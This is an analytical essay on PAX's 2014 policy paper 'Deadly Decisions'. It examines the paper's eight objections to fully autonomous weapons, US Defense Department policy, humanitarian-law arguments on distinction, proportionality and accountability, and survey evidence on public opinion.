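# PAX's "Deadly Decisions: 8 Objections to Killer Robots" (2014)

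## The report, its authors and its central claim

Fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners against them call killer robots, select and engage targets without human intervention. Merel Ekelhof and Miriam Struyk wrote *Deadly Decisions* (2014), a policy paper of about thirty pages, for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The paper sets out eight objections to these weapons and asks states to ban them before anyone builds one.

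PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi, is based in Utrecht and works with people in conflict areas and with citizens in the Netherlands. Its first publication to touch on killer robots was a 2011 paper on drones, *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* In April 2013, PAX and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. PAX sat on the campaign's steering committee alongside Human Rights Watch, the British organisation Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts in robotics and its ethics.

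The paper draws heavily on these allies. For their account of existing weapons, Ekelhof and Struyk rely on *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published in November 2012. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and co-founder of ICRAC, commented on the draft, and they quote him in several of the eight chapters. Much of their expert testimony therefore comes from people who already favoured a ban, although they include the roboticist Ronald Arkin's more hopeful forecast in a footnote.

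The Campaign got a diplomatic hearing within seven months. On 15 November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The CCW is a treaty under which states restrict particular weapons and decide by consensus. The meeting's subject was "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term diplomats have used since.

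*Deadly Decisions* was meant for that meeting, although PAX's publications page dates it 29 November 2014, which is probably when it was later uploaded. An earlier PAX announcement, *Stop killer robots while we still can*, gives 26 February 2014 as the day the paper was presented at the Campaign's annual conference in London, and quotes Struyk's hope that it would contribute to the discussion in Geneva in May. The text fits the earlier date, since it refers to the May meeting as still to come and the latest news story in its notes is from December 2013.

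### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

Ekelhof and Struyk define fully autonomous weapons as weapons that "can select and engage targets without human intervention". In the next sentence they add that the human is effectively out of the loop, so that there is "no (or very limited) meaningful human control". These two descriptions differ. If a gun picks its own targets while an operator watches, with half a second to stop it, it doesn't meet the first description because a human can intervene, but it may well meet the second because half a second allows only very limited control.

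This loose use of "fully autonomous" comes from Human Rights Watch, which had sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a human command, one with a human "on the loop" attacks under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and one with the human "out of the loop" needs no human input. Human Rights Watch applied "fully autonomous" to the last group and also to supervised weapons whose supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. Ekelhof and Struyk adopted this wider usage without the explanation. They also do not say how much control is enough to be "meaningful", a question that states still dispute.

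Ekelhof and Struyk give the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets, which detects an incoming rocket and recommends a response to an operator, who must decide almost at once whether to fire. They also describe the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that ships have carried since 1980, which can search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. They write that human oversight of such systems is minimal, "if it exists at all", but argue that the systems are not fully autonomous, because they often work in a structured environment. They cite the SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, as an example.

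That reason is not in their definition. It comes from a distinction that Sharkey drew and Human Rights Watch had quoted. An automatic machine carries out a pre-programmed sequence or moves in a structured setting, like a robot arm that paints cars, whereas an autonomous machine works in open surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. On this view, Phalanx is only automatic. The sentry robot differs from Phalanx because, according to Human Rights Watch, it could not fire without a human command. However, an engineering journal had reported that it also had an automatic mode.

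Two test aircraft, the British Taranis and the American X-47B, are closer to what Ekelhof and Struyk fear, though neither was armed at the time. They presume that both designs would eventually attack people as well as equipment, and they call the X-47B's unaided take-offs and landings on aircraft carriers a possible first step towards a fully autonomous weapon. They concede that there is no reason for international law to forbid an autonomous landing.

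According to "Deadly Decisions", there were precursors to killer robots in 2014 but no finished example. The report is not quite consistent about this. A later chapter states that all current weapons have a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that human oversight may not exist. The report also quotes, without comment, a United Nations human rights statement of December 2013 that killer robots were already "a reality".

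It is unclear which weapons the ban would cover. A treaty limited to weapons that operate in open surroundings would still allow ship-defence guns, but a treaty against weapons under very limited human control might outlaw them. PAX has since defined autonomous weapons more carefully. Its current account, *Killer Robots*, describes them as weapons that apply force based on sensor inputs, so that for some time after activation the user does not know exactly where and when they will attack. PAX now wants states to prohibit such weapons where meaningful human control is missing and to regulate the rest.

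### The American directive

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Ekelhof and Struyk report that under this policy autonomous systems will deliver only non-lethal force unless department officials decide otherwise. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had understood the policy in much the same way, and its notice at the time, *New US policy*, even described a requirement that a human always be "in-the-loop" for lethal force.

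The directive is more permissive than that. The text of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sorts weapons by the approval they need. Three kinds of use go through the ordinary procedure for buying weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, may apply lethal force.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select humans as targets.
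- Other autonomous weapons may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Any other use needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary could waive most of the conditions for that approval, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

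Ekelhof and Struyk correctly reported the rule for unsupervised weapons and that it has an exception. They left out supervised weapons, which the directive does not limit to non-lethal force, and they made an approval procedure sound like a near-ban. This misreading has persisted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to "a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

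The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force, but it does not promise a human decision behind each shot. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the requirement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, not manual control of it. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term.

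The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. The new version is longer and adds ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the department for leaving the clause on human judgment as ambiguous as before.

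Since then the policy has become less settled. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. That may overstate the memo's legal effect, because the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as part of the directive in late March. A larger change may come from a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a hasty revision might shorten testing or curtail human judgment. The 90 days ran out in early September, but it is unclear whether a new version has taken effect. The last confirmed text dates from January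 2023.

### The eight objections

Several of the objections use terms from international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 36 of the same treaty, from which the British organisation takes its name, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, which is called a weapons review. The Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

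In the order in which Ekelhof and Struyk give them, the objections are these:

1. **Killing without a heart.** To kill without a human decision is unethical by nature, because it removes compassion and judgement from the taking of life.
2. **Lowering the threshold.** Leaders who need not risk their own soldiers will find it easier to start a war and to continue it, with less resistance from parliament and public.
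3. **Distinction.** Machines cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, least of all where fighters hide among the population.
4. **Proportionality.** Machines cannot weigh military gain against human suffering, which calls for judgement case by case.
5. **Accountability gap.** When a fully autonomous weapon breaks the law, neither the robot nor its programmer, manufacturer or commander can adequately bear the responsibility.
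6. **The lack of transparency.** States can develop these weapons out of public view and use them in secret, deniable attacks.
7. **Unanticipated consequences.** The weapons will spread fear and hatred in the countries under attack and may expose civilians in the attacking country to retaliation.
8. **The problem called proliferation.** Cheap and easy to copy, the weapons will reach many states and armed groups, and nobody can foresee what will happen when they fight one another.

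### The question behind the objections

Ekelhof and Struyk call their overarching concern ethical, and they take its wording from Christof Heyns, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In a May 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Heyns granted for the sake of argument that these weapons could obey international humanitarian law and would save lives on average. Heyns then asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong" to let a machine choose whom to kill and when, and argued that if it is, no level of technical ability can justify using such weapons.

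Anyone who thinks it inherently wrong to delegate the decision to kill to a machine can therefore reject these weapons on that ground alone, because better sensors or fewer deaths would not make the delegation acceptable. Others still have to weigh the practical and legal dangers.

*Deadly Decisions* says that it examines all eight concerns in order to answer Heyns's question, but most of them cannot answer it. Distinction and proportionality are irrelevant here because Heyns has assumed that the machines obey the law. A weapon's price affects how far it may spread, not whether its use is wrong in itself. Only "Killing without a heart" addresses the question directly, though the accountability gap perhaps bears on it too, if part of what makes a killing wrong is that nobody can be held accountable for it. The remaining objections make better sense as separate reasons for a ban, addressed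 to readers whom the moral argument does not persuade.

### What PAX asked of states

The paper ends with three recommendations. States should engage in a diplomatic process that leads to a comprehensive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Until they negotiate a binding treaty, they should observe a moratorium. They should also develop national policies on these weapons and begin to work out language on concepts such as "meaningful human control".

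PAX went further than Heyns, who had called only for a moratorium. Its proposed moratorium is also broader on paper than the ban it leads to, because it also covers research, testing, assembly, transfer and acquisition. Ekelhof and Struyk do not say how a state could suspend research on weapons that share so much of their technology with unarmed aircraft, although they complain elsewhere that developers can put off scrutiny until they arm a machine. Their third recommendation asks states to settle what meaningful human control is, which in effect leaves negotiators to decide which weapons the ban would cover.

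The eight objections rest on different kinds of support. Those about distinction, proportionality and accountability combine legal argument with a judgement about what software can and cannot do. "Killing without a heart" is a moral argument, though PAX also supports it with an American opinion survey. For the other four, PAX relies mainly on evidence about people and weapons: research on soldiers' reluctance to kill, the secrecy of drone strikes in Pakistan, anger at drones in Yemen, and an armed drone in the hands of Hezbollah. None of this evidence comes from fully autonomous weapons, which by PAX's own account did not yet exist, so it supports the objections only to the extent that such weapons would resemble existing drones and older arms.

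## Objections argued from ethics and law: human judgement, civilians and responsibility

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) a civilian bus that an army uses to carry soldiers, and that returns to purely civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. As a more specific version of this example, suppose a commander launches a munition to circle above a twenty-kilometre stretch of road for three hours and attack any vehicle that looks like the enemy's troop transports. The bus fits that description. An hour after the launch, the soldiers get off, villagers get on, and the munition destroys the bus.

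The munition has worked exactly as its makers intended. The case is a useful test of PAX's objections about compassion, distinction, proportionality and accountability because each implies a different explanation of what went wrong.

### Killing without a heart

Ekelhof and Struyk conclude that fully autonomous weapons are "by nature unethical", but they argue mostly from the weapons' effects. They start from Heyns's view that decisions over life and death require compassion and intuition, which humans may have and robots do not. They add that emotions can restrain cruelty, since some soldiers desert when a state orders them to kill civilians, and most are reluctant to kill. An army of machines would lack this restraint, so war would become crueller. In the bus case, a pilot who saw the villagers climb aboard might not have fired.

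Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replies that human emotions are the problem. *Report on Activities* (2014), by Mary Wareham, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records his debate with Noel Sharkey at the May 2014 meeting. Arkin called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that properly developed weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, told the same meeting that only human beings can be inhumane and that computers do not commit rape. On this view, a frightened gunner who had lost friends that morning might have treated the villagers no better. Arkin supported a moratorium on the weapons but thought a ban premature. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he suggested that there may be a moral imperative to use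 them if they reduce casualties.

Ekelhof and Struyk had partly anticipated this by pointing out that a commander can send out a robot in anger or revenge. Heather Roff of ICRAC made a similar point against Sassòli, noting that rape is often state policy. Arkin and Sassòli seem to be thinking of soldiers who lose control, while Ekelhof, Struyk and Roff seem to be thinking of crimes ordered by commanders or governments. Replacing soldiers with machines would probably mean fewer killings out of panic, but also fewer refusals when a government orders a massacre. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Sassòli himself noted in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that there were still no agreed parameters for comparing machines with human beings in attack.

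Struyk relied less on effects in her Geneva speech of 15 May 2014, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW*. She said that "the very heart of the issue is human dignity" and that states should not allow killer robots even if they could obey international humanitarian law. Her argument is roughly that only a moral agent, someone able to think and reflect, can appreciate what it means to take a life. Killing people without such an agent's decision treats them as things, which she considers wrong however few die, so evidence about casualties cannot answer her argument. She thought that such killing also injures the dignity of the soldiers and citizens in whose name the machines kill.

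A better reply is that people already kill without knowing whom they kill. A gunner who shells a road makes no decision about any particular traveller, and few would call artillery an affront to dignity for that reason. The American delegation said in Geneva that weapons remain tools and that humans decide when and where to deploy them. If so, a moral agent did decide in the bus case, though only in general terms. The argument then holds only if the machine itself is the killer or if respect for people requires a human decision about each attack. Thomas Nash of Article 36 took the second position at the meeting, arguing that the principles of humanity can be seen to require human moral reasoning "over individual attacks".

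In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University and a co-founder of ICRAC, conceded that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics had acknowledged. But he argued that the moral basis of the rule of distinction counts against these weapons, whatever the consequences of using them.

By 2026 the dignity argument had become mainly an argument against weapons that target people. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". But the ICRC (2026) states in an advocacy paper that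 it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. That position fits the dignity argument better than PAX's total ban does, since destroying an unmanned radar violates no one's dignity. However, it does not fully follow the principle, because it would let autonomous weapons attack tanks with people inside.

### Distinction

Ekelhof and Struyk's third objection is that killer robots cannot obey the law protecting civilians. In many modern wars fighters hide among civilians, and an attacker must understand the situation and people's intentions to tell them apart. Machines, they argue, understand neither. Human Rights Watch had illustrated the point with a fearful civilian and a threatening enemy combatant, whom a soldier can distinguish only by understanding what each intends to do.

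This argument treats two tasks as one: recognising what an object is and judging what the law says about it. Sharkey's evidence was about recognition. At a parliamentary briefing in London in April 2013, he said that vision systems could just about tell a human from a car, but not from a statue or a dog on its hind legs. Ekelhof and Struyk added that laboratory systems for recognising faces did not work on moving people in real time. These limits have since been overcome. Commercial cameras follow and identify faces in a moving crowd, and general-purpose AI models can describe a photograph of a statue in detail and often name the person it portrays.

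According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed and sound, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". A profile based on the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship.

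Recognising targets is harder on a battlefield than in photographs. The ICRC lists darkness, weather, hacking and enemy deception among the causes of error, and considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead to immediate lethal force, whereas software that advises causes harm only if a person acts on the advice. These problems are serious, but they concern error rates, which engineers can reduce, and they do not show that machines can never recognise a target.

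Legal status is another matter, because it often depends on things that no sensor registers. The ICRC gives several examples:

- A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the participation lasts.
- A soldier who lays down a rifle in order to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it.
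- A white flag means surrender to some states, including France and Belgium, and only a wish to talk to others, including Canada and the United States.
- A wounded fighter may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy line for help, and in each case it is unlawful to attack.

The bus is another example. The munition correctly matched it to the profile, and its outline was the same after the soldiers got off. Better cameras would have helped only if they could also have shown who was aboard and why.

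Arkin and Sharkey's real disagreement was over whether machines could match humans at discrimination, meaning telling civilians from combatants. In 2009 Arkin speculated that they might within twenty years. Sharkey wrote in 2012 that human-level discrimination, with common sense and battlefield awareness, "may be computationally intractable". Progress since then favours Arkin on the general question, because AI models now reason about everyday scenes in ways that Sharkey doubted were possible. This does not show that a weapon can do the same in combat, where the relevant facts may be hidden and the enemy is trying to mislead it.

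The ICRC objects that a generalised profile, fixed before launch, cannot cover all the signs that a person is protected. This objection does not depend on whether common sense is computable. A designer might replace the profile with a learning system that interprets each scene afresh. But the ICRC also holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and it thinks this likely of systems that change their behaviour after activation. A weapon that can interpret the context may therefore be too opaque to use lawfully, while a simpler, more predictable one would miss that context. Someone may find a way to solve this problem, but more accurate recognition would not be enough.

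The remaining objection is strong for attacks on people and on objects that are only sometimes military, such as a hotel that houses troops for a week, but weak for attacks on warships and missiles. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The draft text that states were considering in August 2026 contained neither rule.

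Ekelhof and Struyk make a stronger claim in their summary than in their argument. In the text, they call it "highly unlikely" that designers could make these weapons comply with the law better than humans do. In the summary box, they write that the weapons "cannot be programmed" to make sound decisions about who is a civilian, although their next sentence limits the difficulty to machines as they "currently" are. Struyk left out that qualification in her speech. Human Rights Watch (2016) later wrote more mildly of "significant obstacles" to compliance.

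### Proportionality

Proportionality matters only if the target is lawful. Once the soldiers had left the bus, there was no military advantage to weigh. If they had stayed aboard and the driver had stopped beside a crowded market, an attacker would have had to weigh the military advantage of attacking the bus against the likely deaths in the market.

Ekelhof and Struyk argue that no machine could apply the proportionality rule, which weighs military advantage against civilian lives. The two have no common measure, so lawyers rely on human standards. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonable person" would have judged, and ICRC commentary refers to common sense and good faith. The possible situations are perhaps infinite, they argue, and programmers cannot reduce them to a formula for a machine to follow.

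The last step of the argument is weaker now than in 2014, because software that learns from examples does not need a programmer to write a rule for every situation. In principle, it could learn to imitate the judgements of experienced commanders, who also have to decide without a common measure. Ekelhof and Struyk's example of a soldier who approaches with or without raised hands does not support the argument, because it concerns surrender rather than proportionality.

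Their argument that the rule requires human judgement is stronger. The law places its duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC infers that people must judge an attack's lawfulness and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine process. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) likewise holds that humans must endorse any weighing of civilian casualties against military advantage. Even a machine that matched every commander's verdict would not satisfy this requirement, because a person must make the judgement.

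The strongest answer is that a human must judge but can do so beforehand. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, gives the example of Phalanx, the ship-defence gun. A commander sets it to fire freely only when fast objects resembling missiles are almost certainly hostile. Similarly, a commander could release an autonomous aircraft over an area of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy. Israel made a similar proposal in Geneva. A human would restrict the territory, targets and tasks, and the weapon would wait for human input when the situation was unclear.

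The ICRC accepts this approach but shows how demanding it is. The user must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for the whole period. This includes accounting for foreseeable changes after launch and for indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure a city depends on. Nobody could assess all this for twenty kilometres of inhabited road over three hours, though it might be possible for a patch of open sea over ten minutes. The ICRC therefore wants limits on duration, area and number of strikes, and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present.

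Even under narrow limits, military advantage changes as a battle develops, so a judgement that was sound at launch may be out of date an hour later. Sassòli wanted the system to receive constant updates for this reason. The ICRC adds that a device for switching the weapon off does not by itself meet the duty to take precautions. The law may require the attacker to use a different weapon if one is feasible and would let a person intervene in time to reduce civilian harm.

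So advance limits answer the objection at sea and perhaps in empty desert, but much less in towns, where Ekelhof and Struyk expected the fighting. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted in its *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) that governments have not agreed which uses to prohibit beyond the broader provisions of existing law. The compendium asks detailed legal questions about 43 scenarios and, as UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* explains, deliberately gives no answers.

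Here too Ekelhof and Struyk are more cautious in the text than in the box. In the text they find it "difficult to determine" whether robots will ever be able to weigh an attack, but in the box they say that machines "without meaningful human intervention" will be incapable of it. Müller could almost agree with the claim in the box. The dispute is over whether a commander who sets the limits in advance has intervened meaningfully.

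### The accountability gap

Ekelhof and Struyk argue that killer robots create an accountability gap. Someone must be answerable when a weapon kills unlawfully, but they consider the robot, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander, and find a reason to excuse each one. If nobody is answerable, they argue, the law loses its power to deter.

In the bus case, punishing the munition would be pointless. Sharkey compared it to threatening a washing machine, and Ekelhof and Struyk add that it would not satisfy the victims and might let the military shift blame onto its equipment. The programmer wrote part of a program that may have millions of lines and that no one fully knows. The manufacturer assembled components from many suppliers and may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits. The commander chose the road and the hours but did not select the bus as a target.

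Much of this reasoning comes from Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots*. As Ekelhof and Struyk present it, an autonomous agent's actions originate in that agent, so no one else can be held responsible for them. Blaming the makers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Müller, who rejects the conclusion, states the remaining premise, which is that a war can be just only if someone can be morally and legally accountable for serious wrongs committed in it. If autonomous weapons make such accountability impossible, no one may use them.

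The comparison with parents fails for a weapon of this kind because it uses "autonomous" in two senses. A grown-up child is autonomous in having goals and being able to reflect on them, whereas the munition is autonomous only in that it picks targets by running a program without further human intervention. Ekelhof and Struyk define their weapons in this second sense. Running without supervision does not make a program's actions its own. Sparrow seems to have recognised the difference, since the published version of *Robots and Respect* places questions about responsibility at the upper end of the range of autonomy, well above anything like a complicated landmine.

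Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at the University of Giessen, gave the legal reply in Geneva. He argued that the decisive moment in establishing responsibility is "the launching of the attack", and that the programmer, the commander and a civilian supervisor would all remain subject to the law. ICRAC objected that the launch is not the final decision, because people have handed a further one to the machine. Wareham reports that ICRAC described a gradual transfer of control and responsibility from humans to machines.

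The ICRC has since taken a position close to Marauhn's on timing, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. It holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because people must assess whether the attack is lawful and the weapon then selects and strikes targets without them. Users must still do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. PACE also treats the weapon as a tool that a human uses to commit the crime. This makes it harder for the commander to say that the machine chose the bus. If armies in that region often borrowed buses and gave them back, the commander should have expected this and was wrong to launch the munition for three hours. If the commander had no idea what the munition might strike, the ICRC would call the launch "tantamount to blind firing".

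That reply weakens the dignity argument, because the more firmly the law treats the commander as the one who killed the passengers, the harder it is to maintain that a machine decided their deaths. A critic can still say that the commander decided too vaguely and too early, but that objection is to the quality of a human decision, and stricter limits on time and area would partly address it.

Ekelhof and Struyk's wording again varies. They first conclude that new technology could make it "more complex" to attribute accountability, then that any mechanism of responsibility would be impossible to implement, and the box repeats the stronger claim. In her speech, Struyk said only that killer robots "may lead" to an accountability vacuum. The cautious version is easier to defend. Whether users can reasonably foresee and control what these weapons do is still an open concern for Blanchard and Bruun,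 and the ICRC's legal paper excludes the problem of holding users to account. Sassòli saw advantages in the weapons but thought that the accountability of those who produce and program them needed clarification.

A smaller gap would remain even under clear rules. Suppose the commander checked carefully and had no reason to expect the bus to change hands. The villagers are dead, and perhaps nobody is guilty. Müller accepts this outcome. We call deaths accidental when an earthquake stronger than anyone could have expected brings down a well-built bridge, or when a properly licensed drug harms a few patients, and we do not give up bridges or drugs. The comparison is imperfect because the people who run those risks also share the benefits, while the villagers gained nothing from the munition. But a bomber crew that makes an honest and reasonable mistake also leaves nobody to convict, and that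 has not led states to ban bombers.

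## Objections argued from surveys, drones and earlier weapons

Ekelhof and Struyk report that when PAX staff tell an audience about killer robots, people usually react with confusion and then shock, and that nobody has ever found the idea attractive. They take this as a sign that killing without meaningful human intervention is "inherently abhorrent". Unlike the dignity argument, this is partly a claim about what people think, which surveys can test. Evidence can also bear on their predictions that the weapons will spread, provoke hatred, make wars easier to start and help governments hide what they do.

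### Public revulsion

People who attend PAX's talks are not a representative sample of the public, so Ekelhof and Struyk also cite a survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts. Carpenter (2013), in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, reports the answers of 1,000 Americans whom the polling company YouGov questioned in May 2013. In the first question, respondents were told that humans pilot drones remotely but that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire on their own. They were then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. 39% strongly opposed the trend, 16% somewhat opposed it, 26% favoured it and 18% were not sure. In answer to a second question, 53% supported the campaign for a treaty and 19% opposed it.

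Carpenter also varied the survey's wording. Some people read about "lethal robots" and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, while others read about robotic weapons and a campaign to ban them. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the campaign's alarming name does not explain the opposition.

This is good evidence that most Americans disliked the idea in 2013. But Ekelhof and Struyk go beyond it when they write that defence specialists share the public's disgust. In their footnote, they report only that disapproval was highest among respondents with a "military status", and soldiers or veterans who answer an online poll are not necessarily defence specialists.

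A later poll, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, found majorities against killer robots in most of the countries it lists, but not in India, where half supported them, or in Israel, which split evenly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) describes a similar Ipsos poll, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned in December 2020. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans about developing AI-enabled weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that a plurality opposed developing them, but a majority supported it if other nations did so first.

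| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | Trend toward use in war | 26% | 55% |
| Ipsos | 18,795 people, 26 countries | Use in war | 22% | 61% |
| Human Rights Watch, 2020 poll | Nearly 19,000 people, 28 countries | Use | 21% | 62% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 poll | Americans | Development by the US | 39% | 48% |
| Same poll | Americans | Development by the US if other nations go first | 53% | 32% |

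Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already tested how firm the opposition was. His experiment gave some respondents a reason to want the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary, according to *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016). Respondents given no such reason opposed them by 48% to 38%.

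Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that these hypotheticals all favored the weapons. None asked respondents to imagine the weapons killing civilians or running out of control. She argued that the method measures how far people will set moral concerns aside for practical reasons, much as a ticking-bomb scenario raises support for torture. Horowitz replied that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so a neutral question may record an opinion they barely hold, whereas in a real debate governments and campaigners would supply context. He also noted that Carpenter's survey would count a pacifist as an opponent, even one with no view on autonomy.

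Carpenter is right that favourable hypotheticals cannot reveal a conscience. But Horowitz needed to show only that opposition changes when the reasons do, and later work supports him. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a June 2022 experiment with 999 Americans, participants read about a commander in a United Nations operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, who had to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone to strike a suspected training camp near civilians. With no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When participants learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing it doubled. When they learned that the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to make that mistake, the odds rose a further tenfold, which implies that roughly six in ten chose it.

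In a separate sample of 300, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37%, so much of the aversion seems to come from a belief about accuracy. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, and concern for human dignity predicted opposition only weakly. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, by contrast, 66% of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line. People may give moral reasons sincerely and still change their choice when the expected number of dead civilians changes. The experiment also assumed that a strike would happen, so preferring one drone did not mean approving of it. People who thought the two equally accurate still tended to choose the human pilot, so some of the revulsion PAX appeals to would remain even with better sensors.

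Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found similarly mixed results in two American surveys. Moral conviction is common, but some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, repeated the test of targeting risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded to that risk in similar ways, though overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

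The newest American polls date from the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Human Rights Watch reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. In a February survey of 1,976 adults, published in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In the same survey, 21% favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, and 49% wanted research without deployment. In a March poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 66% wanted military safeguards, but the question combined autonomous weapons with domestic mass surveillance, so we can't tell which of the two worried people.

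A survey of 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 found milder views. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. One was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. It had the lowest average rating of the six in every country, but that average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The word "defense" and the battlefield setting probably raised its ratings. People do hold real opinions about such weapons, but these range from clear rejection to lukewarm acceptance depending on the question, and don't amount to the settled horror that Ekelhof and Struyk describe.

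### From disapproval to illegality

Ekelhof and Struyk appeal to the Martens Clause, which refers to the public conscience, to argue that pursuing a weapon of which citizens disapprove so strongly should count as "a violation of international law". Wareham records that delegates in Geneva often referred to the clause in May 2014. In *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018), Human Rights Watch announced its report arguing that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause.

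The argument works only if the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, which lawyers dispute. On a narrow reading, it only stops states from claiming that anything not forbidden by treaty is allowed, because custom and general principles still bind them. On a broad reading, a weapon that violates public conscience can be unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* points out that concerns about public conscience have driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons. This gives states a reason to write a new rule, but it does not prove that the rule already exists.

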